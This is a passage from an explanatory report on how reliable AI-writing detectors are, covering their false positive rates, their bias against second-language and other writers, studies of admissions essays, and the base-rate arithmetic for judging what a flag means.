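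Turnitin's 1 per cent claim covers only documents in which the software labels more than 20 per cent of the text as AI. If a student's own essay scores 15 per cent, Turnitin has mislabelled some of the sentences, but the essay doesn't count towards the 1 per cent. The company introduced this cut-off in May 2023, after finding that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory tests. At first it left low scores visible with an asterisk, because teachers had said they didn't want them hidden. It now hides them, which protects students from the least reliable results and also makes the remaining results look better.

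Turnitin accepts that being cautious about flagging text means it will miss some AI writing. It says a paper it scores at 50 per cent could contain as much as 65 per cent AI writing. It also warns that results for papers of only a few hundred words tend to be all or nothing, so a short essay that mixes a student's writing with a chatbot's may come back as entirely AI.

In 2023 Turnitin also published a "sentence-level false positive rate" of around 4 per cent. The name is misleading. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* explains it as the likelihood that a highlighted sentence is human-written, which is different from the share of human-written sentences that the software highlights. On average, about two of every 50 highlighted sentences would be human-written. But if a student wrote the whole essay, every highlighted sentence in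 it is a mistake.

Most of these mistakes occur close to AI-written text. In Turnitin's analysis, 54 per cent of the wrongly highlighted sentences were directly next to AI writing, and another 36 per cent were two or three sentences away. In October 2026 the company changed its English model to improve accuracy where human and AI writing meet. The 4 per cent figure is more than three years older than the current model, so it shouldn't be applied to it.

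Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports an independent test of Turnitin. Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University who also founded an AI company, ran 81 sample essays through it. Some were written entirely by people, some came entirely from ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and others mixed human and AI text. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays.

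Turnitin's percentages were much less reliable. They were often too high when AI had written between 15 and 40 per cent of the words, and consistently too low when it had written 70 per cent or more. A teacher who treats 30 per cent as minor and 60 per cent as serious could therefore put a student in the wrong group.

Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that the scores move in the right direction, since "papers with more AI writing receive higher AI scores". He added that the study used a small set of artificially mixed documents, and that real submissions could give different results. He is right that the set was small, but this also limits the results that favour Turnitin. Even if all 81 essays had been human, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would have had a 44 per cent chance of flagging none of them. The test is consistent with Turnitin's claim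 but can't confirm it. The low scores for mostly AI-written essays are unsurprising, because Turnitin says it prefers to miss some AI text. The inflated scores for essays with less AI writing are more troubling, because they exaggerate how much a student used AI.

The test shows that Turnitin can misstate how much AI text an essay contains. A student who was allowed some help could easily end up in a dispute about how much they used, so the test doesn't support Atamhenwan's broad conclusion that students who use AI openly and within the rules "have nothing to fear".

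### Why published figures disagree

Pangram 3.3.2 missed none of the passages that Epoch AI generated from basic prompts, but it missed up to 80 per cent of the AI rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's test. These results could both be correct, since the tests used different models and different tasks. Epoch AI asked models for new pieces of about 500 words, while Nakajima and Mizuno had models reduce a scientist's abstract to its main points and then write it out again in no more than 250 words.

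The choice of detector matters too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a test of GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI. The two detectors agreed on 88 per cent. GPTZero labelled 108 of Pangram's 500 AI articles as human, but only 10 of Pangram's 500 human articles as AI or mixed. Nobody knows which detector was right about the 108. The sample left out articles that Pangram had labelled mixed, on which the detectors would probably have agreed less often.

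Genre and length can change a single product's results. Originality.ai flagged 0.3 per cent of the novel extracts in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test and 10 per cent of the fiction in Epoch AI's 2026 test. Jabarian and Imas used extracts nearly twice as long, from novels published before 2000, and chose a threshold to suit those extracts. Epoch AI used work by published short-fiction authors and the detector's default verdict. The software may also have changed between the tests. Nobody can tell which of these differences caused the rise, and neither figure would be a safe guess for a creative writing class.

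The studies also count misses differently. Epoch AI treated a mixed verdict on AI text as a miss, whereas Nakajima and Mizuno counted even a verdict of "AI-assisted" as a catch. Nakajima and Mizuno found high miss rates even though their rule favoured the detector.

Much of the difference comes from the models, which change constantly. Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 abstracts. They trained their own detectors on text from some versions, set each detector to flag 1 per cent of human abstracts, and tested it on text from others.

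Detectors tested on the same model version they were trained on caught a median of 99.9 per cent of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions caught at least 85 per cent for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. For the other two, they caught only 27 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites and 4 per cent of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, although they had caught 99 per cent for the Meta version just before it. These two models' vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Across all pairs of versions, the more the vocabulary differed, the worse detectors trained on one version did on the other. This suggests that the detectors had mostly learned the word choices of particular models, though a correlation can't prove it.

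Training detectors on text from many models does not fully solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors together and counted a flag from any of them, which caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 12 per cent of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged under 1 per cent of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram also had almost no false positives, but it missed from 6.5 per cent of rewrites for GPT-5 to 79.8 per cent for Muse-Glimmer. Its miss rate did not rise steadily with newer models, so a school can't estimate it from the age of the chatbot.

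Companies respond by updating their detectors, and each update makes earlier tests less relevant. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that for some weeks the detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The University of Bristol told staff in its *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) that an update on 14 October 2025 could change a student's score between draft and final submission. Turnitin did not recalculate the old reports, so a student's draft could pass and nearly the same essay could be flagged a week later.

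An update to Pangram may also explain the conflicting verdicts that Requarth describes. James Taranto of The Wall Street Journal reran three opinion pieces from the newspaper study through Pangram's website, and all three verdicts differed from those in the researchers' database. One piece changed from mixed to fully human. Taranto concluded that this discredited any accusation based on Pangram, but the study had used Pangram's second version, and the website was probably running a later one. Requarth, who had cited the episode as evidence against Pangram, added a correction in April 2026, accepting that it is quite accurate on text written entirely by a major model.

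Most of the commercial versions in these tests are no longer on sale. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026. The company says its replacement, Pangram 4, has a false positive rate of 0.0041 per cent, about one in 24,000 documents, and catches 99.66 per cent of AI text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. None of the tests described here used Pangram 4. Turnitin also released its new English model after Atamhenwan's test. Turnitin's list of models whose text it can detect stops at March 2026, so it leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Epoch AI was already using in June. Turnitin may well catch their output, since detectors often work on text from model versions they weren't trained on, but a teacher can't tell from the list whether it does.

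## Are some writers flagged more often than others?

In 2023, detectors wrongly flagged people writing in English as a second language far more often than native speakers. Since then, some detectors have still made more mistakes on second-language writing, while others have shown no measurable difference. Some groups are also flagged more often because they use AI for their writing more than others do. A more accurate detector would reduce the gap in wrong flags, but it could widen the gap caused by differences in AI use.

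### The 2023 study

Most claims that detectors are biased go back to a 2023 paper by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. In March 2023 they ran seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and one of OpenAI's, on two sets of essays. The first set was 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. These came from a Chinese education website and all dated from 2020 or earlier. The second set was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14.

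On average, the detectors flagged 61.2 per cent of the TOEFL essays and 5.2 per cent of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of them, or nearly 98 per cent. A student would face that higher risk only if a teacher tried all seven detectors. Some later accounts misreport this figure. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), for instance, attributes it to a single detector. Even the best single detector flagged 48 per cent, according to Al Ali and colleagues.

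Liang and colleagues blamed the detectors' reliance on perplexity. People with a smaller English vocabulary tend to choose common words, which lowers the perplexity of their writing. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the others. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern among professional researchers, using 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference and submitted before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after adjustment for the reviewers' scores.

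To test the explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's. The average flag rate fell from 61 to 12 per cent. They then had ChatGPT simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the rate rose from 5 to 57 per cent.

The first half of this experiment is more convincing. ChatGPT had rewritten part of each TOEFL essay, which should have made the detectors flag more of them, but they flagged far fewer. The second half is ambiguous, because the detectors may have been reacting to ChatGPT's wording in the simplified essays as well as to the plainer vocabulary.

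The comparison between the two groups has weaknesses too. Chinese TOEFL candidates and American 13-year-olds differ in age, education and task as well as first language, and about 90 essays from each group is a small sample. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Liang and colleagues acknowledged the small sample and warned that detectors built on newer models might behave differently. The study is good evidence that schools should not have trusted those seven products in 2023, but it can't provide an error rate for a detector in use today.

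### Second-language writers in later tests

In a test Turnitin published in October 2023, its detector's false positive rate on texts of at least 300 words was only slightly higher for second-language writers, and the difference was not statistically significant. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that the company found a significant gap on shorter texts, which the detector does not normally accept. Most of the second-language texts were short school-level writing tasks, because Turnitin could not find a comparable public collection of the full-length university work that many of its customers check.

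In 2024, researchers at ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE (an admissions test for American graduate schools), trained their own detectors on 10,000 essays by GRE candidates and 10,000 by ChatGPT, covering 50 writing tasks. Jiang, one of the researchers, reports accuracy close to 100 per cent, and the study found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The detectors used perplexity as one of their inputs, so using perplexity doesn't have to produce bias. A detector trained on thousands of second-language essays can presumably learn that plain wording is normal for human writers.

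A school couldn't easily copy this. ETS knew the questions in advance, tested candidates under supervision and within a time limit, and had a huge supply of genuine answers. Most teachers have only a few dozen essays on a new question.

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the 2023 study in Czech and got the opposite result for perplexity. Essays by learners of Czech had a typical perplexity of about 32, compared with 24 for essays by native-speaking schoolchildren. Learners probably use a narrower vocabulary, which lowers perplexity, but they also make grammatical mistakes, which raise it. Czech has many word endings, and the mistakes seem to affect perplexity more than the vocabulary does. The English essays from the 2023 study still showed the original pattern when measured with the same software, with a perplexity of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones.

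None of the three Czech-language detectors in the study was consistently more likely to wrongly flag learners' essays than native speakers'. One wrongly flagged 48 per cent of the learners' essays and 28 per cent of the native speakers', but the native speakers' files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character that the detector apparently treated as a sign of human writing. Replacing these with ordinary spaces raised the native speakers' rate to 58 per cent, higher than the learners'.

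The third detector, a commercial product called Plagramme, flagged two of 100 learners' essays and one of 100 native speakers'. These samples are too small to rule out a modest difference. Plagramme also works in English, so Al Ali and colleagues ran it on the essays from 2023. It flagged 23 per cent of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is a large improvement on 61 per cent, but still a serious bias. Nobody has identified the cause, though perplexity doesn't explain it, because Plagramme's scores had almost no relationship with perplexity.

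Other recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites a test of 16 detection systems by Stowe and colleagues in which English learners' essays were more likely to be flagged. A 2026 review of research on medical students, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, gives median false positive rates of 55.7 per cent for non-native speakers and 3.2 per cent for native speakers across six experiments. These figures are so close to those from 2023 that they probably come mostly from early detectors, so quoting them as the risk a student faces now would be a mistake.

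### The effect of professional editing

When studies compare groups of writers, the groups always differ in more than language. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each text with an edited version of itself. From the editing company Wordvice, they obtained 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays, along with versions edited by the company's native-speaker editors. If a detector penalises second-language English, it should flag fewer of the edited texts than of the originals.

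About 105,000 of the documents dated from 2018 to 2022, so any flag on them was almost certainly wrong. For eight of the 13 detectors, the table gives the share of these documents that each one flagged.

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
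| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing roughly halved MAGE's false positives, as the bias theory predicts. (Another table in the paper gives a larger drop for the same period.) Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ instead flagged more texts after editing. Replacing an odd phrase with the usual one makes a text more predictable, which may be why detectors based on word probabilities flagged edited texts more often. Heavier editing tended to move a detector's scores further in whichever direction they shifted, although the amount of editing explained at most 4 per cent of the variation.

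The differences between detectors are much larger than the effect of editing, but the highest rates may partly reflect the choice of threshold. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. A detector that flags every document at that threshold might do much better at another. One of the three authors also works for Wordvice. The study shows that wording alone can raise or lower a score, but it included no commercial products, so it doesn't give the error rate of any detector that a university is likely to have bought.

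It also makes it hard to advise students. Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, found that the detectors they tested were especially likely to misclassify easy-to-read texts and did well on complex ones. Based on this finding, a student would write longer sentences to avoid being misclassified, but based on the Fast-DetectGPT research, they would avoid polishing their sentences. Students usually don't know how either change would affect the result from their university's detector.

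Kirichenko argues that the circumstances in which a text was written can be mistaken for signs of whether a person or an AI wrote it. A strict brief, house rules or a website's template can all make human writing more uniform. In a collection of 1,882 Russian texts, the source's name alone was enough to separate the human texts from the AI ones almost perfectly. In another test, removing the formatting used for emphasis changed a confident "machine" verdict to "human", although the words stayed the same. Some of the gap in the 2023 comparison could likewise reflect how the essays were collected and formatted, because all the TOEFL essays came from one website and all the American ones from another collection.

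### Autistic writers, dialect and race

Some autistic students and academics have said that people or detectors mistake their writing for AI. To test this, Chambers and Kelley collected about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar kinds of personal stories. OpenAI's free detector from 2019 flagged 1.9 per cent of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5 per cent of the others. Posts in the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on about 33,000 posts cut to 300 words. The gap remained, at 1.7 against 1.2 per cent.

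This difference of about five posts per thousand is statistically significant but far smaller than the gap in the TOEFL study. Chambers and Kelley suspect the true gap is larger, because some autistic people post in general forums and some non-autistic people post in the autism forums. But the two sets of forums discuss different subjects, and some posts date from after ChatGPT's release, which could also affect the comparison. Perplexity was no lower in the autism forum posts, so the explanation for the TOEFL essays does not apply here. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on a current commercial detector.

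*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared a wider range of groups by running four freely available detectors on human-written texts labelled with the writer's race, disability, dialect and other characteristics. The table gives the share of these texts that two of the detectors classified as human, so a lower figure means more false positives.

| Writers | Desklib | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| White students | 86% | 65% |
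| Black students | 87% | 66% |
| Hispanic students | 85% | 65% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander students | 82% | 64% |
| Not English learners | 85% | 65% |
| English learners | 77% | 63% |
| Standard American English messages | 35% | 72% |
| African American English messages | 20% | 52% |
| Singapore English messages | 26% | 25% |

These numbers are useful for comparing groups but not as precise error rates. Basu and colleagues call the measure "recall" but define it loosely, and the interpretation above best fits their discussion. All three researchers work for the company behind Grammarly.

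The differences between the larger racial groups were small. English learners did worse than other students on all four detectors, though only slightly on RADAR. The gaps between dialects were much wider, and African American English did worse than Standard American English on all four. But the dialect samples were tweets and text messages, which are far shorter than commercial detectors normally accept. The study did not test essays written in these dialects, and the results are a reason to do so.

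Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers were twice as likely to say so as white or Latino teenagers. Nobody checked whether the accusations were false, and the detectors their teachers used may have been quite different from the four tested in *BAID*. Still, all four correctly classified Black students' essays as human at least as often as white students'. The gap in accusations may therefore have more to do with whose work teachers suspect, or choose to check, than with how detectors classify the writing.

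### Equal errors and unequal flags

The largest test of commercial detectors on second-language writers used university admissions essays. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants had to confirm that they had written the essays without prohibited help, which from 2023 explicitly included generative AI.

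They ran the essays through GPTZero, which gave them free access, and through Pangram as a check. They counted an applicant as flagged if the detector labelled at least one essay "AI", with high confidence in GPTZero's case.

| Year of application | Applicants flagged by GPTZero | Applicants flagged by Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 17.4% |
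| 2024 | 45.1% | 35.3% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 45.9% |

The 2022 deadline was one day after ChatGPT's release, so the first three rows are in effect false positive rates. These rates are per applicant, and each applicant had several chances to be flagged. Per essay, GPTZero's rate was at most 0.3 per cent and Pangram's about 0.1 per cent. If a "mixed" verdict also counted as a flag, Pangram would have flagged 11.9 per cent of the 2022 applicants.

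Isley and colleagues found no evidence that international applicants, or those who had submitted English test scores, had a higher false positive rate. This is probably the most encouraging finding for second-language writers since 2023, because the study tested current products on real essays. But GPTZero wrongly flagged at most a few dozen of the early applicants, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between groups. Applicants to a competitive American master's programme also write better English than many students who are still learning it, so the finding may not apply to those students.

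By 2025, GPTZero was flagging 69.3 per cent of international applicants and 38.6 per cent of domestic ones. If its false positive rate was still around 1 per cent for both groups, false positives explain almost none of that gap, and most of it must come from differences in how applicants used AI.

Unequal error means that a detector wrongly flags one group's human-written texts more often than another's. Unequal burden means that one group receives more flags overall, for whatever reason, and has to deal with the consequences. Burden can be unequal even when error is equal. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written texts and correctly flags 80 per cent of texts rewritten by a chatbot. Two groups of 1,000 students each submit one essay per student, and a chatbot has rewritten 200 of the essays in the first group and 500 in the second. The detector flags 168 students in the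 first group and 405 in the second. Eight of the flags in the first group and five in the second are false positives.

Language probably explains part of why international applicants are flagged more often. Applicants' grammar, style and clarity improved sharply after ChatGPT's release, and by 2025 the improvement was about twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. But GPTZero can give the same "AI" label to an applicant who only used a chatbot to fix their English and one who copied a chatbot's answer, so the study can't show how many applicants did each.

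But language can't be the whole explanation. Flags were about equally common among applicants with low and high scores on the verbal part of the GRE. The gap between international and domestic applicants was also wider than the gap between those who had to submit English test scores and those who didn't. Age and habit may matter too, since the difference was largest among applicants under 24.

Whether this burden is unfair depends on the rule as well as the detector. This programme banned AI, and an international applicant who used it broke the same rule as a domestic applicant who did. But the rule is less of a burden for native speakers, who need less help with wording. It is also easier to enforce against some kinds of help than others. Application essays were the largest subject category in the Wordvice data, and a detector that works as intended should not flag an essay that a paid human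 editor has improved. An applicant who can't afford an editor and uses a chatbot for similar corrections runs a much greater risk of being flagged.

That risk has grown as detectors have improved. In 2023 a second-language writer could make a false positive less likely by asking ChatGPT for better vocabulary. Current detectors often flag that kind of rewriting, as Karr and colleagues found with published abstracts. Two students who ask for the same help could also get quite different results if they use different chatbots. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, a 2025 study, found that GPTZero gave human-written abstracts an average AI score of 55 per cent after Gemini had improved them and 20 per cent after ChatGPT had.

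### How well people recognise AI writing

Teachers and admissions officers also judge writing without software, but they seldom report AI use when nobody has asked them to look for it. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 guide for educators, describes an experiment at the University of Reading in which researchers secretly added ChatGPT's answers to the students' exams for marking. The markers gave them grades as good as or better than the students' and almost never reported a problem. They may have had suspicions they didn't report, since, as the guide points out, a marker who can't prove a suspicion has a reason to keep quiet.

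People do better when asked directly whether AI wrote an essay. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled human and half AI, and asked them to rate each from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". In a random pair with one essay of each kind, the officers' ratings would rank the AI-labelled essay as more likely to be AI about 70 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Of the essays the officers thought were AI-written, GPTZero had labelled about a third human. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. The experiment measures agreement with GPTZero, since nobody knew for certain who had written the essays, but GPTZero's record on the older applications suggests that its "AI" labels were mostly right.

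Some readers are far better than this. Kirichenko cites a 2025 study by Russell and colleagues in which five expert readers, judging together, misjudged one of 300 articles. They were as accurate as a leading detector, but few schools could have five experts read every essay, and a typical teacher's accuracy is probably closer to the admissions officers'.

The officers' suspicions may have affected who got in. The admissions office did not use a detector or systematically look for AI, yet applicants with flagged essays did worse in the 2023 and 2024 rounds. After adjusting for about 400 other application features, Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for a typical applicant who used AI. When they also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty rose to about 6 points, because AI had improved the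 essays and this had hidden part of the penalty. Factors the researchers could not measure might explain some of this. They don't give a separate figure for international applicants, but if the penalty per essay was the same for everyone, the group with more AI-written essays lost more places.

In the experiment with the five officers, the more strongly an officer suspected AI, the lower the officer rated the essay, even after adjustment for the essay's measured quality. Whether GPTZero had labelled the essay as AI made no clear difference. An applicant who wrote every word but sounded like a chatbot could therefore be marked down without being flagged, and would have nothing to appeal against.

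## How likely is a flagged text to be AI-written?

When a detector flags an essay, the teacher wants to know how likely it is that a model wrote it. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged texts that are AI-written. It depends on the detector's false positive and false negative rates and on the base rate, the share of all checked texts that are AI-written, so a flag from the same detector can be much more likely to be correct in one course than in another. The false positive rate alone is not enough, because it measures only how often the detector flags human writing, and the teacher doesn't know whether a human wrote the essay.

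### Right and wrong flags

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that misses 10 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written ones. If the base rate is 20 per cent, the detector flags 1,800 of the 2,000 AI-written essays and 80 of the 8,000 human-written ones, so about 96 per cent of its flags are right. If the base rate is 2 per cent, it flags 180 of the 200 AI-written essays and 98 of the 9,800 human-written ones, so only about 65 per cent of its flags are right. The percentage falls because there are fewer AI-written essays to find, even though the detector's error rates are the same.

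Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. If $b$ is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, the positive predictive value (PPV) is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{b\,(1-\text{FNR})}{b\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-b)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The numerator is the share of all essays that the detector rightly flags, and the denominator adds the share it wrongly flags. In the first example, the fraction is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.008), or 0.957. The next table repeats the calculation for a much better and a much worse detector.

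| False positive rate | Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20% | 1,800 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 180 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 1% | 2% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 10% | 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 10% | 2% | 180 | 980 | 16% |

All three false positive rates are realistic for some combination of tool and text. The lowest is roughly the rate reported in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), where Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. Turnitin claims a rate below 1 per cent, and Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the fiction in Epoch AI's test.

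The false negative rate has much less effect on the share of flags that are correct. With a base rate of 20 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, 93 per cent of the detector's flags would still be correct if it missed half of the AI-written essays instead of a tenth.

A false positive rate measured on one kind of text also may not hold for another. Visokay and colleagues set a freely available version of Pangram's detector to flag 1 per cent of the human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 per cent of those in English and 28.5 per cent of those that mixed English with another language. At those rates, the share of flags that are correct in the first example would fall from 96 per cent to 83 and 44 per cent respectively. Web pages are full of menus and templates, so student essays may not be wrongly flagged as often, but a school would have to test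 that.

### Estimating the base rate

The base rate, or the share of texts that are AI-written, can matter even more than the choice of detector. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) considers a detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of both human and AI texts. If 1 per cent of essays are AI-written, only 16 per cent of its flags are correct, compared with 95 per cent if half are AI-written. A detector's results on a test set may therefore not apply to a school, where the base rate may differ. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) reported that half of GPTZero's positive results would have been false accusations. That share depended on the numbers of human and AI texts in the test and on the version of GPTZero used, which was an early one.

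No school knows its base rate, but it can still work out the largest share of its flags that could be wrong. Even if students wrote every essay themselves, the share of essays wrongly flagged would be no more than the detector's false positive rate. The share of flags that are wrong is therefore at most the false positive rate divided by the share of essays the detector flags. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero flagged at most 0.3 per cent of essays in any year before ChatGPT and 29.4 per cent in 2025. If its false positive rate hadn't changed, at most about one in a hundred of the 2025 flags was wrong. But if a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent flags 1.5 per cent of a school's essays, up to two-thirds of those flags could be wrong.

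Teachers may also check only the essays they suspect, which raises the base rate if their suspicions are better than chance. When half the essays were AI-written according to GPTZero, admissions officers' suspicions were right about two-thirds of the time. Equally informative suspicions would raise a base rate of 2 per cent to only about 4 per cent among the suspected essays. A flag from the 1 per cent detector would then be right 79 per cent of the time instead of 65. That figure holds only if the teacher and the detector make unrelated mistakes, and a student's own essay that sounds like a chatbot's could easily mislead both.

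### How many people receive wrong flags

Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) estimates that, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Turnitin could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the university's 75,000 papers from 2022. Fewer than 750 students might be affected, since one student could have written several of those papers.

The estimate counts only wrong flags, and in 2022 there would have been almost no correct ones. If a fifth of the papers had been AI-written and the same detector had missed 10 per cent of those, it would have correctly flagged 13,500 papers and wrongly flagged 600. Several hundred wrong flags could therefore be nearly all of a detector's flags or only a small share of them. The estimate also doesn't show how many flags would have led to an accusation, which depends on what teachers do next.

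The number of wrong flags matters even when most flags are right, because each wrong one can lead to a false accusation. *Accused* (2023) applies the 0.02 per cent false-positive rate claimed by Copyleaks, another detector company, to a university of 20,000 students who each submit 20 assignments a year. That would produce 80 false accusations a year if students wrote everything themselves and every flag became an accusation.

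The risk to each student also grows with every essay. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) raised this objection to detectors with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If a student writes 40 essays for a degree and the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{40} \approx 0.33$$

So a third of honest students would receive at least one false flag, and 6 per cent would receive two or more. The share receiving at least one would fall to about 4 per cent if the false positive rate were 0.1 per cent, and to 0.4 per cent if the rate were 0.01 per cent.

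### When mistakes cluster

The 33 per cent figure assumes that a detector's mistakes on a student's 40 essays are independent of each other. But if something about a student's style triggers the detector once, it may well do so again. Imagine 1,000 honest students who write 40 essays each, and a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 40,000 essays, or 400. If the mistakes fall at random, about 330 students receive at least one flag. But suppose the same 400 mistakes all fall on 50 students, whose essays the detector flags one time in five. Nearly all of those 50 are flagged, about eight times each on average, and the other 950 are never flagged.

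When false flags cluster on a few students, fewer students are at risk, but the evidence against them looks overwhelming. A detector that flags 90 per cent of AI-written essays and 1 per cent of human ones is 90 times as likely to flag an AI-written essay as a human one. For the 50 students who receive the false flags, it is only 4.5 times as likely. A disciplinary panel that treated one of these students' eight flags as eight independent pieces of evidence would badly overestimate the chance that the student had used AI.

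The admissions essays allow a rough check on how much this happens, because each applicant wrote about five. Pangram labelled 2.8 per cent of the 2022 essays "AI" or "mixed", and 11.9 per cent of that year's applicants had at least one such essay. If the mistakes had been independent, about 13 per cent would have. The shares for 2020 and 2021 were also slightly lower than independent mistakes would produce. The mistakes therefore clustered a little, but far less than in the imaginary example.

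Other detectors may behave differently. Visokay and colleagues found that the free Pangram model's false positives clustered on particular websites, probably because of those sites' templates.

### Adding a second detector

Running a second detector catches fewer mistakes if both detectors tend to wrongly flag the same essays. Suppose two detectors each have a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. Both would flag one in 10,000 human-written essays. If 2 per cent of all essays were AI-written, more than 99 per cent of the essays that both flagged would be AI-written, compared with 65 per cent for one detector alone. But if the second detector also flagged 30 per cent of the human-written essays that the first wrongly flagged, the figure would be about 85 per cent.

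The seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023 often made the same mistakes. On average, they wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the 91 TOEFL essays, and 18 essays were flagged by all seven. If the detectors' mistakes had been unrelated, at most about three essays would have been flagged by all seven. Many of the detectors relied on perplexity and so shared a weakness.

Detectors that work in different ways may do better. Visokay and colleagues ran the free Pangram model, which is a trained classifier, and Binoculars, which compares probabilities, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. This is good evidence that two detectors can make independent mistakes on human text, but the study tested web pages, not essays.

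The detectors' misses overlapped, so a second "human" verdict is weaker evidence than it seems. The overlap was even greater between the free Pangram model and the commercial Pangram 4. On one benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36 per cent of the AI texts that the free model missed and 4 per cent of those that the free model caught.

The free model wrongly flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 old pages in the sample, and checking those pages with Pangram 4 would have cleared them all. But a school with access to Pangram 4 could have used it instead of the free model from the start.

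The teacher also needs to decide beforehand what to do if the detectors disagree. If a flag from either detector is enough, two independent detectors with false positive rates of 1 per cent each have a combined rate of almost 2 per cent. A teacher who doesn't believe a "human" verdict and keeps trying other detectors increases the chance of a false flag each time.

### Setting a policy cap

A school can use the policy cap proposed by Jabarian and Imas to choose between detectors. It first sets the highest false positive rate it will tolerate. For each detector, it then finds the threshold that keeps false positives under that cap and measures how much AI text the detector misses at that threshold. It can choose the detector that misses the least, or reject them all if they miss too much. This lets the school compare products whose scores mean different things.

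In the 2025 audit, a small change in the cap greatly affected one product. The ranges below cover text from the four models that Jabarian and Imas used.

| Detector | AI texts missed with a 0.5% cap | AI texts missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |

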